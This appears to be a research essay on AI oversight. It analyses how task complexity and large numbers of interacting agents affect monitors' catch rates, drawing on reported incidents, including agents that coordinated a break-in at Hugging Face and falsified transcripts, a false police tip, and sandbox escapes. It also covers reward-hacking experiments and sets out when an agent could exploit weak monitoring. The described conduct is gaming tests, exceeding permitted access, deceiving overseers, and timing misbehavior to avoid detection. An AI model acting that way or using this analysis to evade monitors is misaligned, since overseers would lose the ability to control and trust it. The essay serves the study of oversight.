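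None of the published results compares short runs with long ones, or simple tasks with complex ones. The reviewer also never sees actions taken inside the sandbox, which made up 9,280 of the 10,000 actions in the snapshot. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against an agent that hides its intent, because such an agent's request might look harmless.

### Why approval rates don't reveal misses

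It is tempting to read an approval rate of 99% as a sign that nearly everything was safe. But the same rate is compatible with very different numbers of misses. The following invented cases would all produce 713 approvals and seven refusals:

| | Dangerous requests | Caught | Missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer that misses most dangers | 28 | 7 | 21 | 0 |
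| Reviewer that gets every danger wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 | 7 |

Telling these cases apart requires knowing which approved requests were dangerous. OpenAI used artificial cases to estimate the catch rate because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. That is reasonable, but the estimate applies to daily use only if real dangerous actions are about as easy to recognize as the artificial ones.

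Agreement with users doesn't solve the problem either. The 99.1% means that the reviewer would rarely have blocked something a user had allowed. If tired users had approved a dangerous command, the reviewer would have scored better by approving it too. Trębacz and colleagues also report an effective approval rate of 99.93%, which counts every action inside the sandbox as approved even though nobody reviewed it.

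If a company's approval rate rises as its agents take on longer tasks, the agents may have become more careful, or the reviewers may be missing more mistakes.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

People outside the companies rarely have enough information to judge how often monitoring catches problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It made separate arguments about what models could do covertly, how likely they were to be misaligned, and whether monitoring and other safeguards would limit the harm.

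Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

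A weak monitor may be good enough while agents can't do much damage unnoticed, but it offers little reassurance once they can. The low estimate of risk is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's monitors catch most misbehavior.

METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because they are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the monitors failed on complex runs, had too much to read, or didn't cover the runs at all. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and say they worked only from the report, so they were judging Anthropic's account of its monitoring. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

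Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among the report's disclosures an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. This problem was a lack of coverage, and when no monitor is running, the catch rate is zero however complex the task is.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of behavior. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data, and evaded limits in their own tool for reading web pages. Anthropic says the cases it identified had minimal impact.

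In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, suggesting that it had seen someone near the scene. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators.

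Anthropic told the police 81 days after the tip. The police criticized a two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" it. A monitor may have taken weeks to find the tip, or Anthropic may have found it sooner and spent time investigating. Only the first would be evidence about the monitor's reliability.

Task complexity is unlikely to explain any delay in detection. The model filled in one form on one page, and a monitor looking for false statements to outsiders could have detected the problem from that action alone. A large volume of test runs, or a lack of monitoring on this kind of test, would explain a delay better.

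Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that only checked for violations of those instructions might have read the whole transcript and approved it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

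### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's earlier investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows more clearly how missing coverage can hide an incident. It examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

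Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set that included the fourth case. That case dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

Anthropic's account does not suggest that the fourth case was harder to recognize than the others. Anthropic says each incident involved a single Claude instance that never tried to hide what it had done, unlike the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 agents interacted. The number of transcripts contributed indirectly, because Anthropic had relied on the automated search partly to get through them quickly.

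It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. At one minute each, a person would need about 4,000 working years to review them. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but four is a small sample for estimating the catch rate. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like, and they all came from tests built by the same partner. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% in Claude's review would leave someone about 920 harmless transcripts to check.

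Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also scanned transcripts from recent tests and found several more configuration mistakes that models had used, none of which had led to a compromise of outside systems.

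## Investigating about 1,200 interacting agents

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents took part and organized the attack through messages OpenAI had not meant them to be able to send. Investigators later worked out most of what happened, but only once they had nearly all the records, and they relied on AI analysts they did not fully trust.

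### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Tens of thousands of agents worked in parallel, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

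On July 8, agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most were trying to get a passing score on a task they could not do. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they put much of their effort into learning how the scoring worked. Some hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. On July 11, an agent found a way to extract files from the company's servers. Hundreds of others joined in within hours, and about 700 eventually took part.

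These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

### What one transcript could show

A monitor that knew an agent's instructions could often have seen that something was wrong from that agent's transcript alone, because agents frequently noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

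The same transcript would have revealed little about the scale or organization of the attack. One agent coordinated much of the early work and sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, sometimes through other agents. Each of those nine agents' transcripts would show a stranger's request and the agent's response, but not the plan behind the request.

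Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Viewed alone, such a run might look like an ordinary crash or a poor attempt, because the benefit appeared only in what other agents did later.

The 1,200 agents form about 719,000 pairs, far too many to examine one by one. But most of their communication went through one message board, so the investigators could follow messages from sender to reader instead. Hundreds of private channels would have made the reconstruction much harder.

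Misbehavior can be easier to detect when many agents take part, just as it can be when a single run contains many small traces of it. If a monitor had a 1% chance of noticing the attack in each participant's transcript, and those chances were independent, it would notice the attack in at least one of 700 transcripts 99.9% of the time. In practice, it would do so less often. Still, the number of agents hindered understanding the attack much more than noticing it.

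### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They used roughly $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free, and took no payment.

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged three million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need almost a century of full-time work to read them all. At the highest processing rate OpenAI allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute, AI models could read them all once in about ten minutes.

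For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI found six of the 15 with a more thorough search, then estimated from a larger sample that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

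OpenAI then supplied transcripts from every agent it could find that had used the board. When Wijk and colleagues repeated the test with a new sample, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that sent them and six more to a particular agent. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The test can't detect communication outside the board, although their other searches suggested there was little of it.

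### Analysts that took the agents' side

The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of sub-agents. These agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behavior and picked out passages for people to check. Wijk and colleagues say the agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time.

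The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

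That reply treats the agents' approval of one another as permission from someone entitled to give it. This mistake may lead an analyst to understate misbehavior most when many agents cooperate, since a group can supply a reason for almost anything one of its members does. The second analyst didn't protect against this because it was the same model and made a similar error.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying about what it read, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Greenblatt half-jokingly calls the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI.

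A model from another developer could have provided a more independent check. The investigators could also have mixed in transcripts whose contents they already knew and measured how often the analysts described them correctly. That would have given catch and false-alarm rates for the analysis, which would be especially useful for the findings that nobody had time to verify.

### What limited the investigation

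Missing records had the clearest effect. The first set of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity, and the investigators substantially rewrote their account after receiving the rest. They learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. These falsifications were small, appeared in about 7% of transcripts, and were all obvious tests. An earlier search for deception had missed them. Even the final set had gaps where an agent's environment had reset or its transcript had ended early.

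Interaction between the agents made the available records hard to interpret. Messages were short and full of abbreviations, and they often made sense only if the reader knew what the sender had been doing. The investigators at first took one recurring term for a phase of a joint project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Nearly complete transcripts let them match senders to readers, which resolved many such problems.

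The volume of text remained a problem even though AI could read it quickly. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. The investigators ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts but had little time to read the results of three. Two of those three concerned joint projects and team structures, which were central to understanding how the agents worked together.

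More time would have let them read those results and check more of the originals. Wijk and colleagues believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. The effect of the analysts' bias is harder to judge because the investigators often could not compare a summary with a careful human reading of the same transcript.

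### Which findings are most secure

The main sequence of events is well supported. Hundreds of agents left thousands of traces of the attack, so an analyst could miss many of them and still get the main events right. Hugging Face also had its own records. On July 20 it confirmed that it had already replaced some of the credentials OpenAI had just found among the agents' stored files. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

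The agents' motives are somewhat less certain. The analysts found that 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour had shown interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but the result would hold even if quite a few were wrong.

Claims that something did not happen are weaker, because a single overlooked transcript could contradict them, and the analysts had already missed deception in a transcript they had read. They found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that had done so. They also found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to deceive people rather than automated checks.

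The investigation also covered only part of the incident. OpenAI chose the dates, could remove confidential information from the published account, and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they mention.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's report adds evidence about why nobody stopped the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the server to communicate, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

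The agents' heavy use of the server made it unavailable on July 4. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. The responders rebuilt the server and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or realize how significant the agents' communication was. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents set up a new message board the next day.

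People had therefore noticed the communication two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. They misjudged its importance, and the information did not reach everyone who needed it. The complexity of the agents' behavior may have made the communication's importance harder to see, but it did not hide the behavior.

OpenAI did not detect the attack itself while it was happening. The investigation that connected its agents to the break-in began with another security alert on July 19, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had already announced the incident on July 16. The alarms on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came from tools that monitored OpenAI's servers and network. Such tools can detect the combined effect of many agents without reading transcripts, but they reveal little about what the agents are trying to do.

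OpenAI had monitored agents' reasoning before the incident, but mainly when staff used them for coding, not in research tests like this one. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing. However, OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for, and it does not give a false-alarm rate. That rate is especially important here because the assigned task was to break into software, so a monitor that flagged all hacking would have caught the attack but also flagged agents that were following their instructions.

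### Accidents that nobody foresees

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't readily understand. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next with little chance to intervene.

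Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply. Each fault was manageable alone, but together they made the operators misunderstand the state of the reactor. Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents, because each one adds new interactions.

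OpenAI's server fits that warning well. It was there partly so that agents could get software without connecting directly to the internet, but they also used it to exchange messages and to get out. OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. Perrow would probably have agreed that these factors combined to cause the incident but disputed that such a combination is rare, because a system with enough possible interactions will keep producing unlikely combinations.

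Tight coupling describes only part of the incident. Once agents could run code on Hugging Face's servers, they gained administrative control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours. But the break-in came two weeks after the June alarm, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point. Unlike a stuck valve, the agents also searched for weaknesses and told one another what they found. Combinations that would rarely occur by chance become much more likely when hundreds of agents are looking for them.

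Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others gave a more hopeful account in their research on high-reliability organizations. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had few serious accidents despite dangerous and complicated work. They attributed this to constant training, backup systems, close attention to small failures, and a willingness to let the person nearest a problem make the decision. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even a junior member of the deck crew can stop a landing.

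From this perspective, the most important mistake was the decision on June 27 to let the run continue. One of OpenAI's new rules, based on similar reasoning, expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. They no longer have to understand a complicated situation before stopping it. However, the rule leads to more interruptions of harmless work, and it depends on staff continuing to follow it after many false alarms.

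Critics of the high-reliability research point out that it mostly studied organizations with good records, so it can't show whether others with the same habits still had accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the history of American nuclear weapons, which also seemed to be a success. He found many close calls, some involving safety measures, and concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. A weakness of Perrow's theory is that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, and it is easy to decide after an accident that a system must have had plenty of both.

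A single incident can't show which of these theories is right or how much complexity reduces a monitor's accuracy, because there is no matching case with fewer agents or less communication. The closest comparison is with Anthropic's four incidents, each of which involved a single agent that hid nothing. One of those went unnoticed from January to August 2026, much longer than the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that poor coverage can delay detection more than complexity does. Incidents also become known partly because they cause damage, so the record may leave out cases in which many agents cooperated without attracting attention.

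### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that varied what agents could see of one another's work. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents solved programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They had instructions not to write code specifically to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

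In the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
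| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Luna's high starting rate may come from a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents that saw this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

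In the experiment most relevant to oversight, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it went on to cheat. If six agents could see each rejected cheat and copied it at that rate, every cheat would at first lead to about two more. A monitor can therefore judge nearly every submission correctly while the number of cheats it has to catch keeps growing.

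One reason may be that agents learned from the record how to cheat, as well as getting the impression that cheating was allowed. A rejection removes the apparent permission, but agents can still copy the working method. In the Hugging Face attack, agents likewise reused techniques that others had posted, although they had no approval from OpenAI.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbors. The submissions were unlabeled. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On the second problem, no agent copied the cheat, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

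Warnings worked much better when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one labeled "accepted". An overseer of many agents may therefore have little time to act after a bad solution passes an automated check. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

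## Could an agent choose complex situations for its misbehavior?

Suppose that a monitor catches 95% of misbehavior in simple tasks, which make up 90% of an agent's work, and 50% in complex ones. If the agent misbehaves equally often in both, the monitor's average catch rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

An agent that misbehaves only in complex tasks raises its chance of escaping detection from 9.5% to 50%, even though the monitor is the same.

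An operator who relies on the average can also misjudge which improvements matter. Raising the catch rate in simple tasks from 95% to 99% would lift the average to 94.1% but would not help catch an agent that misbehaves only in complex tasks. Raising the rate in complex tasks from 50% to 70% would lift the average only to 92.5% but would cut that agent's chance of escaping detection to 30%.

### Repeated attempts

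An agent that has to misbehave often would probably be caught even if each attempt had a 50% chance of going undetected. If the attempts were independent, the chance of ten all going undetected would be 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. On average, the agent would get away with one attempt before the monitor caught it.

The attempts may not be independent, though. A monitor that doesn't understand part of a system may miss everything an agent does there, just as it may miss many small traces in one run. Detecting an attempt also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff noticed agents exchanging messages two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and let the run continue. And some harm, such as leaking a secret, takes only one attempt and can't be undone.

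Large numbers of agents can help the overseer. If thousands of copies of a model share a tendency to misbehave in complex tasks, catching one gives the operator a reason to check all the others.

### A reason to misbehave

To exploit weak monitoring, an agent needs a reason to misbehave, knowledge of where monitors are weak, some choice over its situation, and enough competence to succeed there.

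In the best-documented cases, the reason came from the task itself. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organizations. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), it tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

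Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the model in simulated versions of the test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. That is a serious failure, but the model was still pursuing the assigned challenge, so its behavior is weak evidence that an agent would carry a lasting aim from one task to the next and wait for a good moment to act on it.

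There is also some evidence against such aims. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same questions and programming tasks and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that recurs from run to run, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer, while variance is error that changes between runs. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance, even among attempts at the same question. An agent that steadily pursued a hidden goal in long tasks should fail more consistently.

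However, the result doesn't rule out selective misbehavior. An agent that misbehaved in one run out of 50, when it judged the moment right, would look inconsistent by this measure. The researchers also measured the errors of 2025 models on ordinary questions and tasks, and did not test agents that had something to hide.

### Knowledge of the monitor

Agents can learn a lot about their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of an operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

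An agent can tell who runs a test more easily than it can tell what a monitor will miss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face put much of their effort into understanding their scorer and still got it wrong. An agent that tried to learn what a monitor misses by trial and error would risk getting caught, since the monitor in the example above would catch half of its first attempts even in complex tasks.

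An agent might learn about monitors' weaknesses without experimenting, because researchers publish their findings and later models may be trained on them. But an agent that believes monitors generally do badly on complex work could be wrong about a particular monitor. When Xu's monitors had a clear rule for comparing two runs, five of the seven did at least as well in long sessions as in short ones.

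Preparation can matter a great deal when an agent knows what it faces. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one retired monitor's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how well the researchers had prepared the attempts. Operators should therefore be wary of catch rates measured only against unprepared attempts.

### Choice over the situation

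An agent can wait for a complex task before misbehaving, even though users usually decide what it works on. If one task in ten is complex and the agent behaves well in the other nine, all its misbehavior will fall in complex tasks. It doesn't need to remember earlier tasks, because it can apply the same rule separately in each run. Within a long run, it can also choose the step at which to misbehave.

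Waiting for a complex task is less useful to an agent with a specific goal. If the goal is to get a particular password, the agent has to act in a task that gives it access to that password, even if the task is simple and the monitor is good.

Models sometimes take into account whether they are being watched. In 96% of runs in a prerelease test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. Neither result shows an agent saving its misbehavior for complex tasks, but an agent would need this kind of awareness to do so.

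### Competence in complex tasks

Complexity makes work harder for both the agent and the monitor. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, it completes H dependent steps with probability r^H. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, this pattern fit the results better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In one task, agents had to use a tool at each step to follow a hidden chain. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded on chains of two or four steps, but only 27% of the time on chains of 16. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 100% to 7%.

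An agent that wants to misbehave unnoticed has to get the steps right and also escape the monitor. Suppose the simple task takes 5 steps and the complex one 50, with the same catch rates as before. The chance of doing both is:

| Reliability per step | Simple task, 95% caught | Complex task, 50% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 4.8% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 5.0% | 48% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right gains nothing by choosing the complex task, but one that gets 99% right is more than six times as likely to succeed there. The agents in the September 2026 study were mostly small or old. The best current agents can complete much longer tasks, so agents' declining performance over many steps offers less protection than the study's results suggest. METR judged that Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because their capabilities were limited, so that judgment could become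 outdated as models improve.

The table also assumes that the misbehavior takes as many steps as the task. But changing one line of a large program can take a single step, so the task's complexity hinders the monitor without hindering the agent much. Complex misbehavior can be easier to catch. AISI tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, 凤凰网科技 reports. A complex setting may therefore help an agent most when the harmful act is simple.

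Newer models did better overall in these tests. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped without setting off an alarm in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a prerelease version with its safeguards turned off.

### Planning without visible reasoning

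To choose when to misbehave, an agent has to compare its opportunities and predict what a monitor will notice. If it does this in its written reasoning, a monitor that reads that reasoning may discover the plan before the agent acts, even in a very complex task.

On December 2, 2026, AISI published evidence that this protection is weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that make it possible to catch an agent misbehaving. Many of these properties are getting worse in new models, some faster than the researchers had expected.

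One of these properties is how much a model can work out without writing anything down. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

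However, a math problem is self-contained, while an agent that planned to misbehave in a long project would have to keep adjusting to what happened. The math results show that more planning could go unseen, but they don't show that a model can silently manage a deception over hours of work.

AISI also instructed models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. This fits the results for the trained version of Kimi-K2.6, which was generally easier to monitor in longer runs. Long tasks may therefore be a bad choice for misbehavior if the agent needs to reason in writing, even if they suit an agent that doesn't.

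In March 2026, OpenAI described models' written reasoning as generally easy to interpret and monitor. In November, its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more capable, although its two measures were imperfect. Longer output doesn't remove the problem, since OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

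Written reasoning still exposes a lot of misbehavior. OpenAI reported that Astra agents tried to alter the records of their own runs but reasoned about it openly. AISI considers monitoring useful where misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

### Agents that are stuck

Misbehavior could also cluster in hard tasks without any agent choosing them. Agents fail more often at hard tasks, and an agent that has run out of honest options may try a forbidden one. The attack on Hugging Face began with agents stuck on tasks that were probably impossible. Something similar happened when AISI made a test impossible by mistake. One model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

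In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this pressure inside three open models. They had each model write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of story and called the resulting pattern task badness.

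They then gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose over the ten turns before the model first cheated and fell sharply afterward. In runs without cheating, it barely changed over the same period. The researchers also altered the pattern directly. On a task where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness cut the rate to 39%. On another task, adding it raised the rate from 41% to 87%.

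These changes were about ten times as large as the natural rise, so task badness probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without intervention. Most runs without cheating also reached, at some point, the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished failing runs but not the ones that would cheat. Subtracting too much of it caused Qwen to report failed tests as passed.

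Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues expect that misbehavior caused by pressure will appear late in long runs that keep failing. The Traverse audit found destructive actions late in long runs, which fits this prediction. But an agent waiting for a poorly monitored moment might also act late, so timing alone can't identify the cause.

An agent under pressure can still know what it is doing. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that recognized a safety rule and came up with justifications for breaking it. An agent may therefore start a task with no plan to misbehave, get stuck, cheat, and only then try to hide it.

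### How to tell the two apart

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying an agent's progress and the strength of its monitor independently, while keeping the complexity of the task the same. They make opposite predictions in two of the four conditions:

| | If agents choose weakly monitored situations | If agents misbehave under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Task going well, weak monitor | Frequent misbehavior | Little misbehavior |
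| Agent stuck, strong monitor | Little misbehavior | Frequent misbehavior |

The clearest sign that agents choose when to misbehave would be if those that could easily finish the task honestly misbehaved often only when they believed the monitor was weak. Researchers would need a way to identify misbehavior that doesn't rely on that monitor, because otherwise they would count any misbehavior it missed as good behavior.

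Ozer and Nti (2026) came fairly close to this design in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so the final code showed whether a model had cheated. They varied the pressure on the model and told some agents that a human auditor would review every file change.

Two Claude models never cheated in 240 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% to 86% of their runs. Pressure seemed to increase cheating and the auditor notice seemed to reduce it, but neither effect was statistically significant after the planned correction for multiple hypotheses.

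Unplanned analyses gave clearer results. Among the three models that cheated, telling them they had repeatedly failed raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while threatening them with shutdown had no effect. The auditor notice reduced GPT-5.6's rate from 97% to 75% and reduced cheating by Kimi K3, a model added later, from 57 of 60 runs to 26. It made little or no difference to the other three models that cheated.

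Both explanations may be partly right for some models. Failure may give them a reason to cheat, and the chance of detection may affect whether they do. In 35% of the runs with cheating, the agent's reasoning considered whether someone would notice. But agents did not cheat in any of the 280 runs of a further experiment, where one added sentence told them to follow the instructions when a test contradicted them. Agents with a settled plan to misbehave would be unlikely to stop so easily.

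All the tasks were short and unsolvable, so the study can't show whether agents would save their misbehavior for complex work. *The Troy Moment* (2026) studies what makes an agent stop, ask for help or take a forbidden shortcut, and it also uses impossible tasks.

Asking agents about their motives is not a reliable alternative. AISI found in July 2026 that models which admitted to cheating often described it as allowed, possibly because they misunderstood the rules.

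### Inspection games

Overseers can prepare for an agent that chooses when to misbehave, even if they don't know whether such an agent exists. Mathematicians developed the theory of inspection games in the 1960s, largely to plan how to verify arms control agreements. In such a game, an inspector divides limited resources between several sites and should expect a violator to pick the site with the weakest inspection.

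Take two sites and one unit of effort. A full unit would catch 90% of violations at the simple site or 30% at the complex one, and smaller amounts catch proportionally fewer. If the inspector divides the effort equally, the catch rates are 45% and 15%, so a violator who knows this chooses the complex site and faces only 15%. The inspector does best against such a violator by making the two rates equal. With x as the share of effort at the simple site,

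0.9x = 0.3(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.25. With 25% of the effort at the simple site and 75% at the complex one, the catch rate is 22.5% at both. Any other split would leave one site weaker.

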